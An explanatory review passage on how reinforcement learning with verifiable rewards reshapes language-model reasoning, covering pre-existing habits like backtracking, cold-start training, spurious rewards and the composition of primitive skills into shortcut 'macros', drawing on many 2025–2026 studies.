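The experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that a few edits can change a model's responses substantially. The base model wrote 96% of the tokens in the mixed responses, yet these averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's usual 3,248. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, alone raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%. The later substitutions added another 5.2 points, while the base model's own top choices at the same positions added only 1.5. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut the score to 4.5%, so the benefit depends on which words are used and where.

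*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared whole solutions from before and after training and found that models changed how often they used each strategy. In the paper's mathematical model, such shifts can either widen or narrow the range of problems a language model can solve with a limited number of samples.

Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful mixed responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. The responses contained about 240 substitutions each, three quarters of which were everyday changes of wording. In one case, the base model had just added 404 and 405 to get 809. The trained model supplied the word "Wait", and the base model then checked whether it had counted anything twice.

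## Which reasoning habits must be present before reinforcement learning starts?

The base model in that example could already check its work and needed only the word "Wait" to start, but other base models rarely check theirs. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* that such habits explain why the same reinforcement learning greatly improves one model and barely helps another.

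### Four habits in a number game

They trained two models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game in which the player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as $(30-25+3)\times 4$. The game takes little mathematical knowledge but a lot of searching. Both models started with similarly low scores and trained for 250 steps with four rollouts per prompt. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, while Llama finished at about 30%.

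Gandhi and colleagues used another language model to count four habits in the responses. Verification means checking a result, and backtracking means abandoning a failed approach and trying another. Subgoal setting means breaking the problem into smaller ones, and backward chaining means working backward from the target to what would produce it. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama, and even more often than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which still rarely backtracked. Verification and backtracking became more common as Qwen improved, while Llama showed little of either throughout.

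The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers changed the habits directly. Before reinforcement learning, they trained each model on 1,000 Countdown attempts written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had instructed to use particular habits. When the examples included backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance under reinforcement learning. When the examples had an empty chain of thought, or one padded to the usual length with placeholder tokens, Llama stayed at 30% to 35%, so longer responses alone didn't help.

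In another version, every example showed the right habits but ended in a wrong answer. Llama did as well after this cold start as after one with correct solutions. It evidently learned how to search from the examples, and could then learn from the reward which searches succeed. This result may not carry over to problems that depend on knowledge, since Countdown is almost entirely search.

Ordinary pretraining text contains few examples of these habits. Gandhi and colleagues sampled 200,000 documents from collections of mathematical text and found that verification and backtracking were infrequent even there. They selected documents that did contain the habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. Llama then learned Countdown about as well as Qwen, while a control set of the same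 size and format, but with few of the habits, brought little improvement. Because the rewriting model had explicit instructions to include the habits, the experiment shows the effect of text with many examples of them, not the effect of ordinary web text.

### Teaching a model to backtrack

In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted Llama models to attempt a problem, find the faulty step, return to it and continue from there. The base models couldn't produce meaningful examples of this, which the researchers attribute to its rarity in pretraining data. Reinforcement learning therefore had no examples to reward, so they added a cold start before it.

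The researchers built the examples without human demonstrations. A search program generated many partial solutions to each problem and estimated how often each led to a right answer. The researchers then joined failed attempts to better continuations. The model learned most easily from examples that returned to a promising earlier step, and had more trouble with those that placed a wrong solution before an unrelated right one. A cold start can therefore teach a habit that the model hardly ever shows, using material largely from the model itself.

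The right amount of backtracking in the examples depends on the task. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, varied the number of wrong turns in each cold-start example and then applied reinforcement learning. Their tasks were Countdown, Sudoku, and Arc 1D, in which the model must find the rule that transforms a row of cells. The table gives the final accuracy of two of their models.

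| Task and model | No wrong turns | One | Two (Sudoku: five) | Three (Sudoku: ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D, Qwen 3B | 90.1% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Arc 1D, Llama 3B | 91.5% | 85.3% | 87.2% | 82.6% |
| Countdown, Qwen 3B | 38.9% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 32.4% |
| Countdown, Llama 3B | 37.6% | 63.0% | 48.2% | 44.4% |
| Sudoku, Qwen 3B | 14.4% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 0.0% |
| Sudoku, Llama 3B | 9.6% | 23.4% | 25.2% | 26.9% |

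Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking. Countdown scores are clearly best with one wrong turn, but the Sudoku results are too erratic to establish a rule. Qwen's scores of zero at one and ten wrong turns look like failed training runs, and Llama's scores differ by only 3.5 points across the range from one to ten.

Without a cold start, the reward on Sudoku stayed at 0.1, the reward for a wrong answer in the correct format, so the model had learned the format but never found a solution. For Sudoku and Countdown, the cold-start examples came from a conventional solver, which follows one branch until it fails and then returns to the last choice. So the habit of backtracking doesn't have to come from human writing, although people invented and understand this search procedure.

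### DeepSeek's models with and without a cold start

R1-Zero seems to be a counterexample. It started from the 671-billion-parameter base model DeepSeek-V3 without a cold start, and still came to write long chains of thought in which it reconsidered its own work, which became known as the "aha moment". R1's cold start fixed R1-Zero's poor readability and language mixing, but it can't have been necessary for reflection or high scores on competition problems, since R1-Zero had achieved both.

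But R1-Zero doesn't show that reflection was new, because V3 may already have reflected occasionally, and V3's pretraining data isn't public. Smaller models provide some evidence. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of training to ten base models from several families, using about 8,000 mathematics problems for each. They tracked Gandhi and colleagues' habits, but replaced backward chaining with enumeration (going through the possible cases).

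Qwen's 7B and 32B base models already showed the habits often, and reinforcement learning barely changed how often, although their scores rose. An "aha moment" in one of these models is therefore poor evidence that reward created the habit. The habits increased more in other model families. In Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, verification and enumeration became three to four times as common. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of responses to about 50%, and the average score on six benchmarks rose from 27.6% to 49.6%.

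The Mistral model's starting rate of "nearly 0%" could still include enough examples of reflection to learn from, although Zeng and colleagues describe reflection as emerging from scratch. One pass through 8,000 problems with eight rollouts each produces 64,000 rollouts, so a habit that occurs in one of every 1,000 responses would appear about 64 times. The Mistral result shows that a habit can be rare at the start, but not that it can be absent.

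The trained Mistral model also outscored its base by 13 to 30 points at every $k$ up to 128. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that training did more than rerank answers the base model could already produce. But training could have the same effect by making a rare habit common, because that would raise the success rate on many problems that the base model solved less than once in 128 attempts.

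Direct training didn't work on an older 7B model from Mistral. The model developed none of the habits, and its longer responses were gibberish in several languages, so response length is a poor sign of better reasoning. A model that backtracks also doesn't always do it well. Qu and colleagues examined a 32B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, splitting its chains of thought wherever words such as "Wait" marked a change of direction. On problems with more than 40 such segments, later segments often brought no improvement and sometimes reduced accuracy. Taking a majority vote after fewer segments worked better.

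### Models with known pretraining data

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, so that the researchers would know everything in the training data. The data combined general mathematical text with up to three sets of worked solutions. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions in computer code, each in a different format, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in prose. After pretraining, the researchers could tell which set a response resembled.

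During reinforcement learning on grade-school problems, a 150M model pretrained on all three sets began using the TinyGSM format for nearly every response before it finished its first pass through the problems. Its largest gain in accuracy came at the same time. By the end of training, pass@64 had fallen slightly. A stronger KL penalty preserved some prose solutions, kept pass@64 stable and reached about the same pass@1.

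Reinforcement learning doesn't always favor the format the base model uses most. One base model gave 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but training made TinyGSM dominant. If a model only chose between two formats, the policy gradient would always shift probability to the one with the higher success rate, however rare it was. Most of the runs fit this pattern. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, that format became dominant even though TinyGSM solutions were more accurate at the start, and the final score was lower. Reinforcement learning can therefore converge on an inferior way of working that the model already has.

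Model size also affected the outcome. The 1B model pretrained on all three sets ended up answering mostly in prose, even though prose was initially its least common format and was less accurate than TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at solving problems in prose, so that format may have had more room to improve. The final format is therefore hard to predict from the initial frequencies, even when the experimenters know all the data.

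Reinforcement learning did more than change which format the model used. After training on grade-school problems alone, the 1B model pretrained on all three sets improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on the harder MATH-500. But in every run, the format that came to dominate had appeared in the model's pretraining data. Format is only a rough proxy for ways of reasoning, since two programs in the same format can use different procedures.

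Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, asked how much exposure pretraining must provide. They generated arithmetic problems from graphs of quantities that depend on one another and put the problems in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. This let them vary the number of operations separately from the setting. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. Their models had 100 million parameters and were pretrained on 10 billion tokens.

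In one experiment, pretraining included problems with 2 to 20 operations in a familiar setting, but only two-operation problems in a second setting. Reinforcement learning then used problems of all lengths from both settings. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its skills to that setting. At 1%, it learned to solve even 20-operation problems there.

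The 1% figure isn't a general threshold. If the shares refer to tokens, 0.1% of this pretraining is about 10 million tokens, more than the 8.3 million that changed Llama's performance on Countdown. But Llama was a far larger model that had already learned arithmetic and English, and it was trained on its examples in a concentrated block just before reinforcement learning. The small model had to learn an unfamiliar setting from examples scattered through its training.

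Problem difficulty also matters. In another experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20, by up to 42 points. The researchers call the 11-to-14 range the model's "edge of competence". Training on much easier or much harder problems didn't produce the same gains. On problems within the pretraining range, pass@128 didn't rise, but it was already close to its maximum.

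Zhang, Neubig and Yue think this reconciles studies that find only sharpening with those that find new abilities, because the two groups of studies tested problems with different amounts of pretraining coverage. That may explain why some base models gain nothing at large $k$, but not why trained models often fail on problems that their base models could solve.

They also tested a middle stage, called mid-training, in which the model continues to predict text but on data closer to the later tasks. They estimate that one reinforcement learning prompt with six rollouts takes as much compute as about 20,000 tokens of mid-training. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. The best split for those problems still used most of the compute for reinforcement learning.

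### Improvement from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) had found before Clay and colleagues that random rewards can help. In *Spurious Rewards*, they report training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several faulty rewards and testing it on MATH-500. Its score rose by 21.4 points with random rewards, 24.1 with rewards for wrong answers and 13.8 with rewards for format alone, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. But according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with faulty rewards, and Qwen's own gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

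Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to a bias in GRPO's clipping rule. Random rewards should raise each token's probability as often as they lower it, but clipping typically takes effect once that probability has changed by 20%. A token with a probability of 90% can't rise by 20%, so the upper limit never affects it, while the lower limit still limits its fall. A token at 2% reaches its upper limit at 2.4%. On balance, the rule therefore favours tokens that are already likely. In this model, it would strengthen a tendency to reason in the style of computer code. If such responses are more often right, accuracy rises even though the reward provides no information.

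Others attribute the gains to contamination, the presence of test problems in the pretraining data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that faulty rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Contamination is well supported for MATH-500, but it doesn't by itself explain why a random reward would trigger retrieval.

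*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) casts doubt on both explanations. Its training data didn't overlap with the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's data, and clipping under random rewards mainly changed how random the model's output was. *Checking the Checkers* adds that the clipping bias seems too small to teach the model anything and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve, which suggests the general strength of the starting model matters. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

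Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that was measured too low. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, notes that critics put the untrained model at 64.3%, while the paper reported 49.4%. Measured from the higher figure, training with random rewards added about 6 points and training with correct rewards about 14. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's base models do much worse with the official chat format, so the format of a prompt can make a model score below its ability. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the original team, found an irrelevant prompt that raised the score by 19.4 points without any training.

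Random rewards brought the model to about 71%, and lowering the temperature alone brought it to 69% in Karan and Du's experiments. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from making the model's usual behaviour more consistent. Mao and colleagues found further evidence that the prior drives the results. They trained a model with coin-toss rewards on prompts of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included instructions for solving a mathematics problem. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so it isn't peculiar to Qwen. An improvement after RLVR can be credited to the reward only if a control with random rewards fails to produce it.

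### How long the starting style lasts

Installing a habit can take little training, but reinforcement learning doesn't preserve every habit taught in the cold start. When Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with all four habits, reinforcement learning on Countdown strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened backward chaining and subgoal setting. Each of the weakened habits persisted when the priming examples paired it only with backtracking. Whether a habit survives therefore depends on which other habits the model was taught, as well as on how useful the habit is.

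A cold start can also do lasting harm. Zeng and colleagues first trained Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short, high-quality solutions. Its score rose at once, but under reinforcement learning it peaked lower than the base model did, and it checked its work and enumerated cases less often. Supervised training for 500 steps did more damage than training for 100. Similarly, Qwen stopped exploring its useful habits after a cold start with empty chains of thought. Imitating even correct examples can make a habit so rare that reinforcement learning has trouble restoring it.

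The habits that survive training can change form. Early in Countdown training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A reader can still follow this search, but the text no longer explains why the model rejects each attempt. An outcome reward doesn't encourage such explanations unless they help the model reach the answer.

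In these experiments, the starting style strongly influenced the later one but didn't permanently constrain it. They provide less evidence about whether training also produced unfamiliar habits, because the researchers mostly counted habits and formats they had named in advance. Those counts wouldn't have included a new way of reasoning.

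## Can reinforcement learning build new strategies from skills the model already has?

Researchers can only recognise a new way of reasoning if they know which ones the model started with. Several groups have therefore taught models separate skills without showing them combinations, then tested whether the models learn to combine the skills through reinforcement learning. A primitive skill, which many papers call an atomic skill, is a single operation needed in a longer solution. Composition is the use of several primitive skills in one solution.

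### Functions inside functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another appends the string's mirror image. Applied in that order, they turn "abb" into "ab" and then "abba". In the opposite order, they turn it into "abbbba" and then "aba". So a model that knows both functions must still apply them in the right order.

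The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all 25 functions one at a time. The model was given each definition while it generated worked examples, but was then trained on those examples with the definitions removed, so it had to learn what each function name meant. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning, using an outcome reward, on problems with one function inside another. The training problems used only some of the functions, and the test problems used the rest.

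Accuracy rose from about 5% to about 30% on problems with three nested functions, and from 1% to 15% on problems with four, although no training problem had more than two. A copy of the model trained only on single functions reached about 90% accuracy on those but stayed near zero on problems with three or more.

Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, which samples responses, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. Trained this way on the same two-function problems, the model reached only 15% accuracy on pairs, compared with 64% for reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on three-function problems never exceeded 2.6%.

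Before reinforcement learning, the model's most common mistake on three-function problems was to ignore the nesting, for instance by applying only one of the functions. After training on pairs of functions, it never did this, and most of its remaining errors came from getting a single function wrong.

Some of what it learned carried over to Countdown, the number game described earlier. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved 17% of three-number Countdown problems. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including nested functions raised it to 35%, with no reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model without the Countdown basics failed completely. The small gain from single functions shows that the larger gain didn't come from reinforcement learning in general, though practice with longer problems of any kind might have had a similar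 effect.

On the harder problems, the trained model's lead over the model it started from grew with more attempts instead of reversing. With five nested functions, the lead was 4 points at one attempt and about 25 points at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found only sharpening because they used problems that base models could already solve.

However, composition wasn't entirely new to this model. It already had a high pass@k on two-function problems, and Llama's pretraining data surely included plenty of code with nested function calls, so reinforcement learning had correct solutions to reinforce. More surprisingly, training on pairs also let the model solve longer combinations, including some that the starting model almost never got right in 1,000 attempts.

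### A grammar with a length limit

Abdulsalam and colleagues removed the doubt about pretraining by generating all the data themselves. In their artificial language, each of 20 letters can expand into one or more strings, and no two letters share a string. A small network was trained on random chains of single steps, each of which either expanded a letter or contracted a string back into its letter. The reinforcement learning task was to contract a long word into the single letter it came from.

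In one of their grammars, "a" can expand to "qs", "q" to "nd" and "s" to "iq". The word "ndiq" therefore comes from "a", and contracting it takes three steps:

$$\text{ndiq}\to\text{qiq}\to\text{qs}\to\text{a}$$

The model has only 256 tokens, and it has to write out the word before and after every step. The shortest step-by-step solution fits within this limit at difficulty level 1, but it is one step too long at level 2 and four steps too long at level 5. To solve the harder problems, the model has to find a shorter route.

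With 1,024 samples per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of the 16 problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 samples.

It did this with steps that were not in the pretraining data. A macro step combines several consecutive contractions. For example, a model could turn "qiq" directly into "a", because "iq" contracts to "s" and the resulting "qs" contracts to "a". The jump from "bae" to "a" described earlier is another macro step. A parallel step performs independent contractions at once, such as turning "ndiq" into "qs". Either shortcut reduces the three-step solution to two steps.

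For about the first 5,000 iterations, the model mostly got better at ordinary contractions. Macros then became more common and overtook ordinary contractions by about iteration 12,500, and parallel steps spread later still. By the end, the model had already used most of its macros at earlier checkpoints, so it was drawing on a repertoire it had built up.

The training mix didn't include levels 4 and 5. The model learned its shortcuts on levels 1 to 3, where it sometimes succeeded, and those shortcuts then worked on problems it had never solved in over 32,000 samples. Training thus made the model often produce solutions it had never sampled before. A model's success rate on a problem before training can therefore badly underestimate how much training on related problems will improve it.

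According to the paper's main text, the model is given only the starting word, but according to an appendix, it is also given the target letter. If it is given both, it could jump straight from the word to the answer, and the researchers' check would count this as a valid macro. But such jumps would differ from problem to problem, which doesn't fit well with the heavy reuse of earlier macros.

### Why imitating successes fell behind

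Rejection fine-tuning improved faster than reinforcement learning at first, then levelled off. The model trained this way explored many unusual steps, but most of them broke the rules of the grammar. Such steps can still earn a reward, because the checker tests only whether the lines connect and the last letter is right.

Suppose one of four rollouts succeeds. It contains a valid macro and an invalid rewrite that happened to do no harm, and all three failures contain the same invalid rewrite. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the whole successful response, including the invalid rewrite. GRPO's comparison within the group, described earlier, reinforces the macro because it appears only in the success. The invalid rewrite appears in all four rollouts, so the updates for and against it cancel out.

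Abdulsalam and colleagues also prove that with unlimited samples and tiny updates, the two methods push the model in the same direction, so this advantage isn't fundamental. The methods differ in practice because each group is small, only four rollouts in this experiment, and training repeats the copying many times.

The same mechanism may explain why imitation did so badly for Yuan and colleagues. Some of their functions leave many strings unchanged. Removing repeated letters from "abc" does nothing, so a response that skips that function can still give the right answer. Imitating such responses would teach the model to skip functions. After imitation, ignoring the nesting was still the model's most common mistake.

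### What pretraining had to supply

Whether the macros appeared reliably depended on the pretraining data. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied a weight $\rho$ that controls how likely the data generator is to pick a contraction when one is possible. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, all otherwise equally likely, the generator picks the contraction with probability 1/4 at $\rho=1$ and 4/7 at $\rho=4$. Models pretrained with a high weight developed macros earlier and used more of them, while those pretrained with a low weight never developed them reliably.

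A higher weight makes contractions more frequent, but it also makes them follow one another more often. To separate these effects, the researchers made a control dataset with about as many contractions as at $\rho=2$ but fewer unbroken runs of them. The model pretrained on it behaved much like the one pretrained at $\rho=1$, so the frequency of the skill mattered less than whether the model had seen it repeated in sequence.

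This makes sense because a macro shortens a sequence of contractions, and reinforcement learning has little to shorten if the model rarely produces such sequences. If the result carries over to ordinary text, complete derivations would prepare a model for reinforcement learning better than the same steps scattered among unrelated documents. The result also means that a list of the skills in the training data isn't enough to predict which strategies reinforcement learning can reach.

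### The same test on a language model

A network trained only on letter rewriting might just memorise useful strings, so Abdulsalam and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model. The model had to simplify Boolean circuits, which are chains of logical operations on true and false values. The researchers replaced the names of the operations with meaningless tokens and used supervised training to teach the model what each one did and how to eliminate one operation at a time. They then trained it using reinforcement learning, with a reward for the final answer and a limit of 128 tokens.

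Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of the 40 circuits whose step-by-step solution fitted, but it rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 samples. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at the four harder levels, with 16 samples each. All of these solutions contained at least one valid macro.

The names of the variables changed from problem to problem, so memorised strings did not help. The table shows how often the trained model correctly used each shortcut on circuits where it applied. Supervised training had demonstrated none of these shortcuts. The symbol ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is true", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

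| Shortcut | Required during reinforcement learning? | Used correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The model found the third shortcut even though training never required it. This shortcut resembles the first two, in which part of the circuit is always true or always false and can therefore be removed. (For example, Y ⊕ Y is always false.) The fourth works differently, and the model never found it. So the new skill extended only to a shortcut closely related to the ones training had rewarded.

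Qwen3-4B didn't find the fourth shortcut, which suggests that it wasn't recalling identities from textbooks. Its training data certainly included Boolean algebra, so it might have recalled identities once it had worked out which token meant "or". But the fourth shortcut is the absorption law, a standard textbook identity, so recall should have produced it too.

### When no combination ever turns up

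Other experiments found that a model can have every skill it needs and still learn nothing. *Primitives and Paths*, by Anqi Qu, used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. F turns 52817 into 28175, and G then turns that into 58175. Each problem needed two to four operations, including at least one F and one G, and a response earned a reward only if every step was correct.

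Three small models learned F and G separately and performed both perfectly. On 150 test problems that mixed F and G, none of the models solved any problem in 64 attempts at each. Some copies of the models also received supervised training on 100 or 300 mixed examples before all the copies went through the same reinforcement learning.

| Model and measure | F and G separately | With 100 mixed examples | With 300 mixed examples |
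|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, pass@1 | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, pass@64 | 0% → 0% | 18.0% → 48.2% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, pass@1 | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, pass@64 | 0% → 0% | 7.3% → 32.2% | 53.3% → 97.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B, pass@1 | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |
| Gemma-3-1B, pass@64 | 0% → 50.0% | 63.3% → 99.1% | 98.7% → 99.8% |

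Neither Qwen model learned anything from reinforcement learning when it had practised F and G only separately. Gemma had looked no more promising, but it went from solving none of the test problems to solving nearly half. Qu then found that, before reinforcement learning began, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. That could mean as few as six successes in 128,000 samples, but it gave reinforcement learning some correct solutions to reward. Qu found this explanation after seeing the result, so it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been. The result also shows that a test set can easily miss the rare successes that determine whether reinforcement learning works.

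Qu proposes to describe a model's position on a task by two measurements. Full-solution support is how readily the model samples complete solutions, which is the effective support discussed earlier. Primitive coverage is how reliably it performs each separate step when the prompt supplies the intermediate result and names the next operation. It equals the success rate on the weakest step:

$$\hat c(x)=\min_j q_j(x)$$

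If a model often succeeds at both the individual steps and the whole task, reinforcement learning amplifies what it already does. If it can do the steps but not the whole task, the task is "composition-limited", and reinforcement learning works only if the model occasionally produces a complete solution. If it rarely succeeds at either, the task is "acquisition-limited", and the model needs some other training first.

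In the remaining case, a model solves whole problems but fails the separate steps. Something close to this happened with copies that had practised F alone and then seen 300 mixed examples. They could almost never perform G by itself, but they did use it in some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning raised their pass@1 from below 1% to between 17% and 40%. Evidently, a model may be able to use a skill only in the context where it learned it. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show whether primitive coverage improves predictions once full-solution support is known. However, knowing both skills did make composition easier to teach. With 100 mixed examples, copies that had practised F and G improved a great deal under reinforcement learning, while those that had practised only F didn't improve.

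Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a similar result with a 1.5B Qwen model and arithmetic on 11 relabelled numbers. Reinforcement learning extended the model's skill to problems with three to five parts if its supervised training had included problems with two linked parts, but brought no improvement if it had practised only the separate parts. They note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding.

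The researchers also tested whether reward would produce a missing strategy, and it didn't. One model had learned only to work forward from the start of a calculation, which suits finding the result but not finding an unknown starting number. On long problems that asked for the starting number, it scored 10.7% before reinforcement learning and 11.0% after. Random guessing among 11 numbers would score 9%, so reward was probably reinforcing little more than lucky guesses. Another model had learned to work both forward and backward but chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning raised its overall score from 47% to about 96%, mostly because it quickly learned when to use each strategy.

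Ma and Anand (2026) ran a larger test with programs that transform coloured grids, reported in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. Models that had practised only one-operation programs solved none of the two-operation tasks after GRPO. After supervised training on 250 examples of two-operation programs, pass@64 reached 33.6% before any reinforcement learning. The examples had to be programs that no single operation could replace. For example, flipping a grid both horizontally and vertically is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, so it doesn't teach a model to combine operations. Reinforcement learning after this supervised training added about two points at 64 samples and nothing at 256 or more. It also added no ability to solve tasks with three or four operations.

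Most of these results make sense if composition is itself a behavior that reward can strengthen only when the model already shows it sometimes. Yuan and colleagues' 8B model combined two functions often enough to learn from it, whereas the two small Qwen models never visibly combined F and G. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion from theory, that reward can strengthen a useful step only if the model already takes it sometimes.

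The training problems also have to require combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed problems that needed two together. Training never rewarded combining skills, so this result doesn't show that reward can't teach it. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

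### Better steps or better plans?

Wang, Li and colleagues seem to contradict all this in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026). They used reinforcement learning only on single operations in four unfamiliar algebraic systems, and their models still improved on expressions with two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, it could afterward solve 22.6% at least one time in eight, and its success rate on those averaged about 60%.

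Their explanation is that the success rates of the steps multiply, as in the earlier examples of long solutions. Raising the success rate of each of five steps from 30% to 70% raises that of the whole chain from 0.24% to about 17%. The product of a model's success rates on the steps predicted its success on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. In this experiment, the models apparently already did the operations in sequence and were limited only by their accuracy. Yuan and colleagues' model, by contrast, often didn't carry out the nested steps at all, so better accuracy on each function helped little.

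Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability, but they set a low threshold for calling a model "incapable". A model with a 0.24% success rate would fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time, so more sampling would probably have solved some of the newly solvable problems without the training. Alongside the gains, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had previously mastered.

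On ordinary mathematics, reward also seems mainly to make the steps more accurate. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) divides problem solving into planning a solution, executing the steps and verifying them. Even a small model could plan a solution to most MATH-500 problems, and GRPO mainly made execution more reliable. On less familiar problems, where the model lacked a plan, training hit what the paper calls a "coverage wall". A good plan combines known steps in the right order, so this wall looks like Qu's composition-limited case, except that here nobody can list the primitives.

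Reinforcement learning can teach a model some new strategies. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, drew each Countdown solution as a tree that shows which calculation feeds into which. After reinforcement learning, models produced correct solutions with tree shapes that training had never included. They learned shallow, balanced shapes such as $(a+b)\times(c-d)$ before deep, lopsided ones, and had lasting trouble with shapes like $a-(b\times(c+d))$, where most of the calculation is on the right. So even when a model can do all the arithmetic it needs, some ways of combining the steps are harder to learn than others.

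### Is a compressed procedure a new style of cognition?

A macro is a new procedure by the definition used here, because the model does in one step what it previously did in several, and nobody showed it how. Macros are good evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent.

This result is much weaker evidence for alien cognition. Anyone who knows the rules can check the jump from "qiq" to "a" by writing in the missing "qs". People also compress their reasoning this way, and Abdulsalam and colleagues compare macros to mathematicians' lemmas and the patterns that chess experts learn to recognize at a glance. The macros also used notation the model already had, and they arose under a tight length limit, so the model could earn a reward on the harder problems only by compressing its reasoning.

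Compression makes reasoning harder to follow. A reader can easily fill in one missing line, but filling in 20 might take an expert an afternoon, and a reader who doesn't know the primitive steps can't fill in any. None of the experiments continued until shortcuts built on other shortcuts became hard to unpack, so they don't show how far repeated compression could go.

In all of these studies, the primitive skills came from pretraining or supervised examples, and reinforcement learning only combined or improved them. Yuan and colleagues don't claim that primitives must be learned this way, but they consider random exploration a very inefficient way to discover complex ones. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) also says it is unclear how far reinforcement learning can teach a language model completely new skills. If the primitives come from human text,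 a strategy built from them may be one no person has used, but it still consists of steps people know.

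## How can training get past tasks the model never solves?

In the experiments on combining skills, reinforcement learning made progress only where the model sometimes succeeded, either on the hardest problems or on related ones. When every rollout on every training problem fails, the model learns nothing from an outcome reward. The task designer or a stronger teacher model can supply the missing information, or the model can find it by searching more effectively. The source matters for forecasts of alien cognition, because a model that learns from a teacher's solutions probably picks up the teacher's way of reasoning too.

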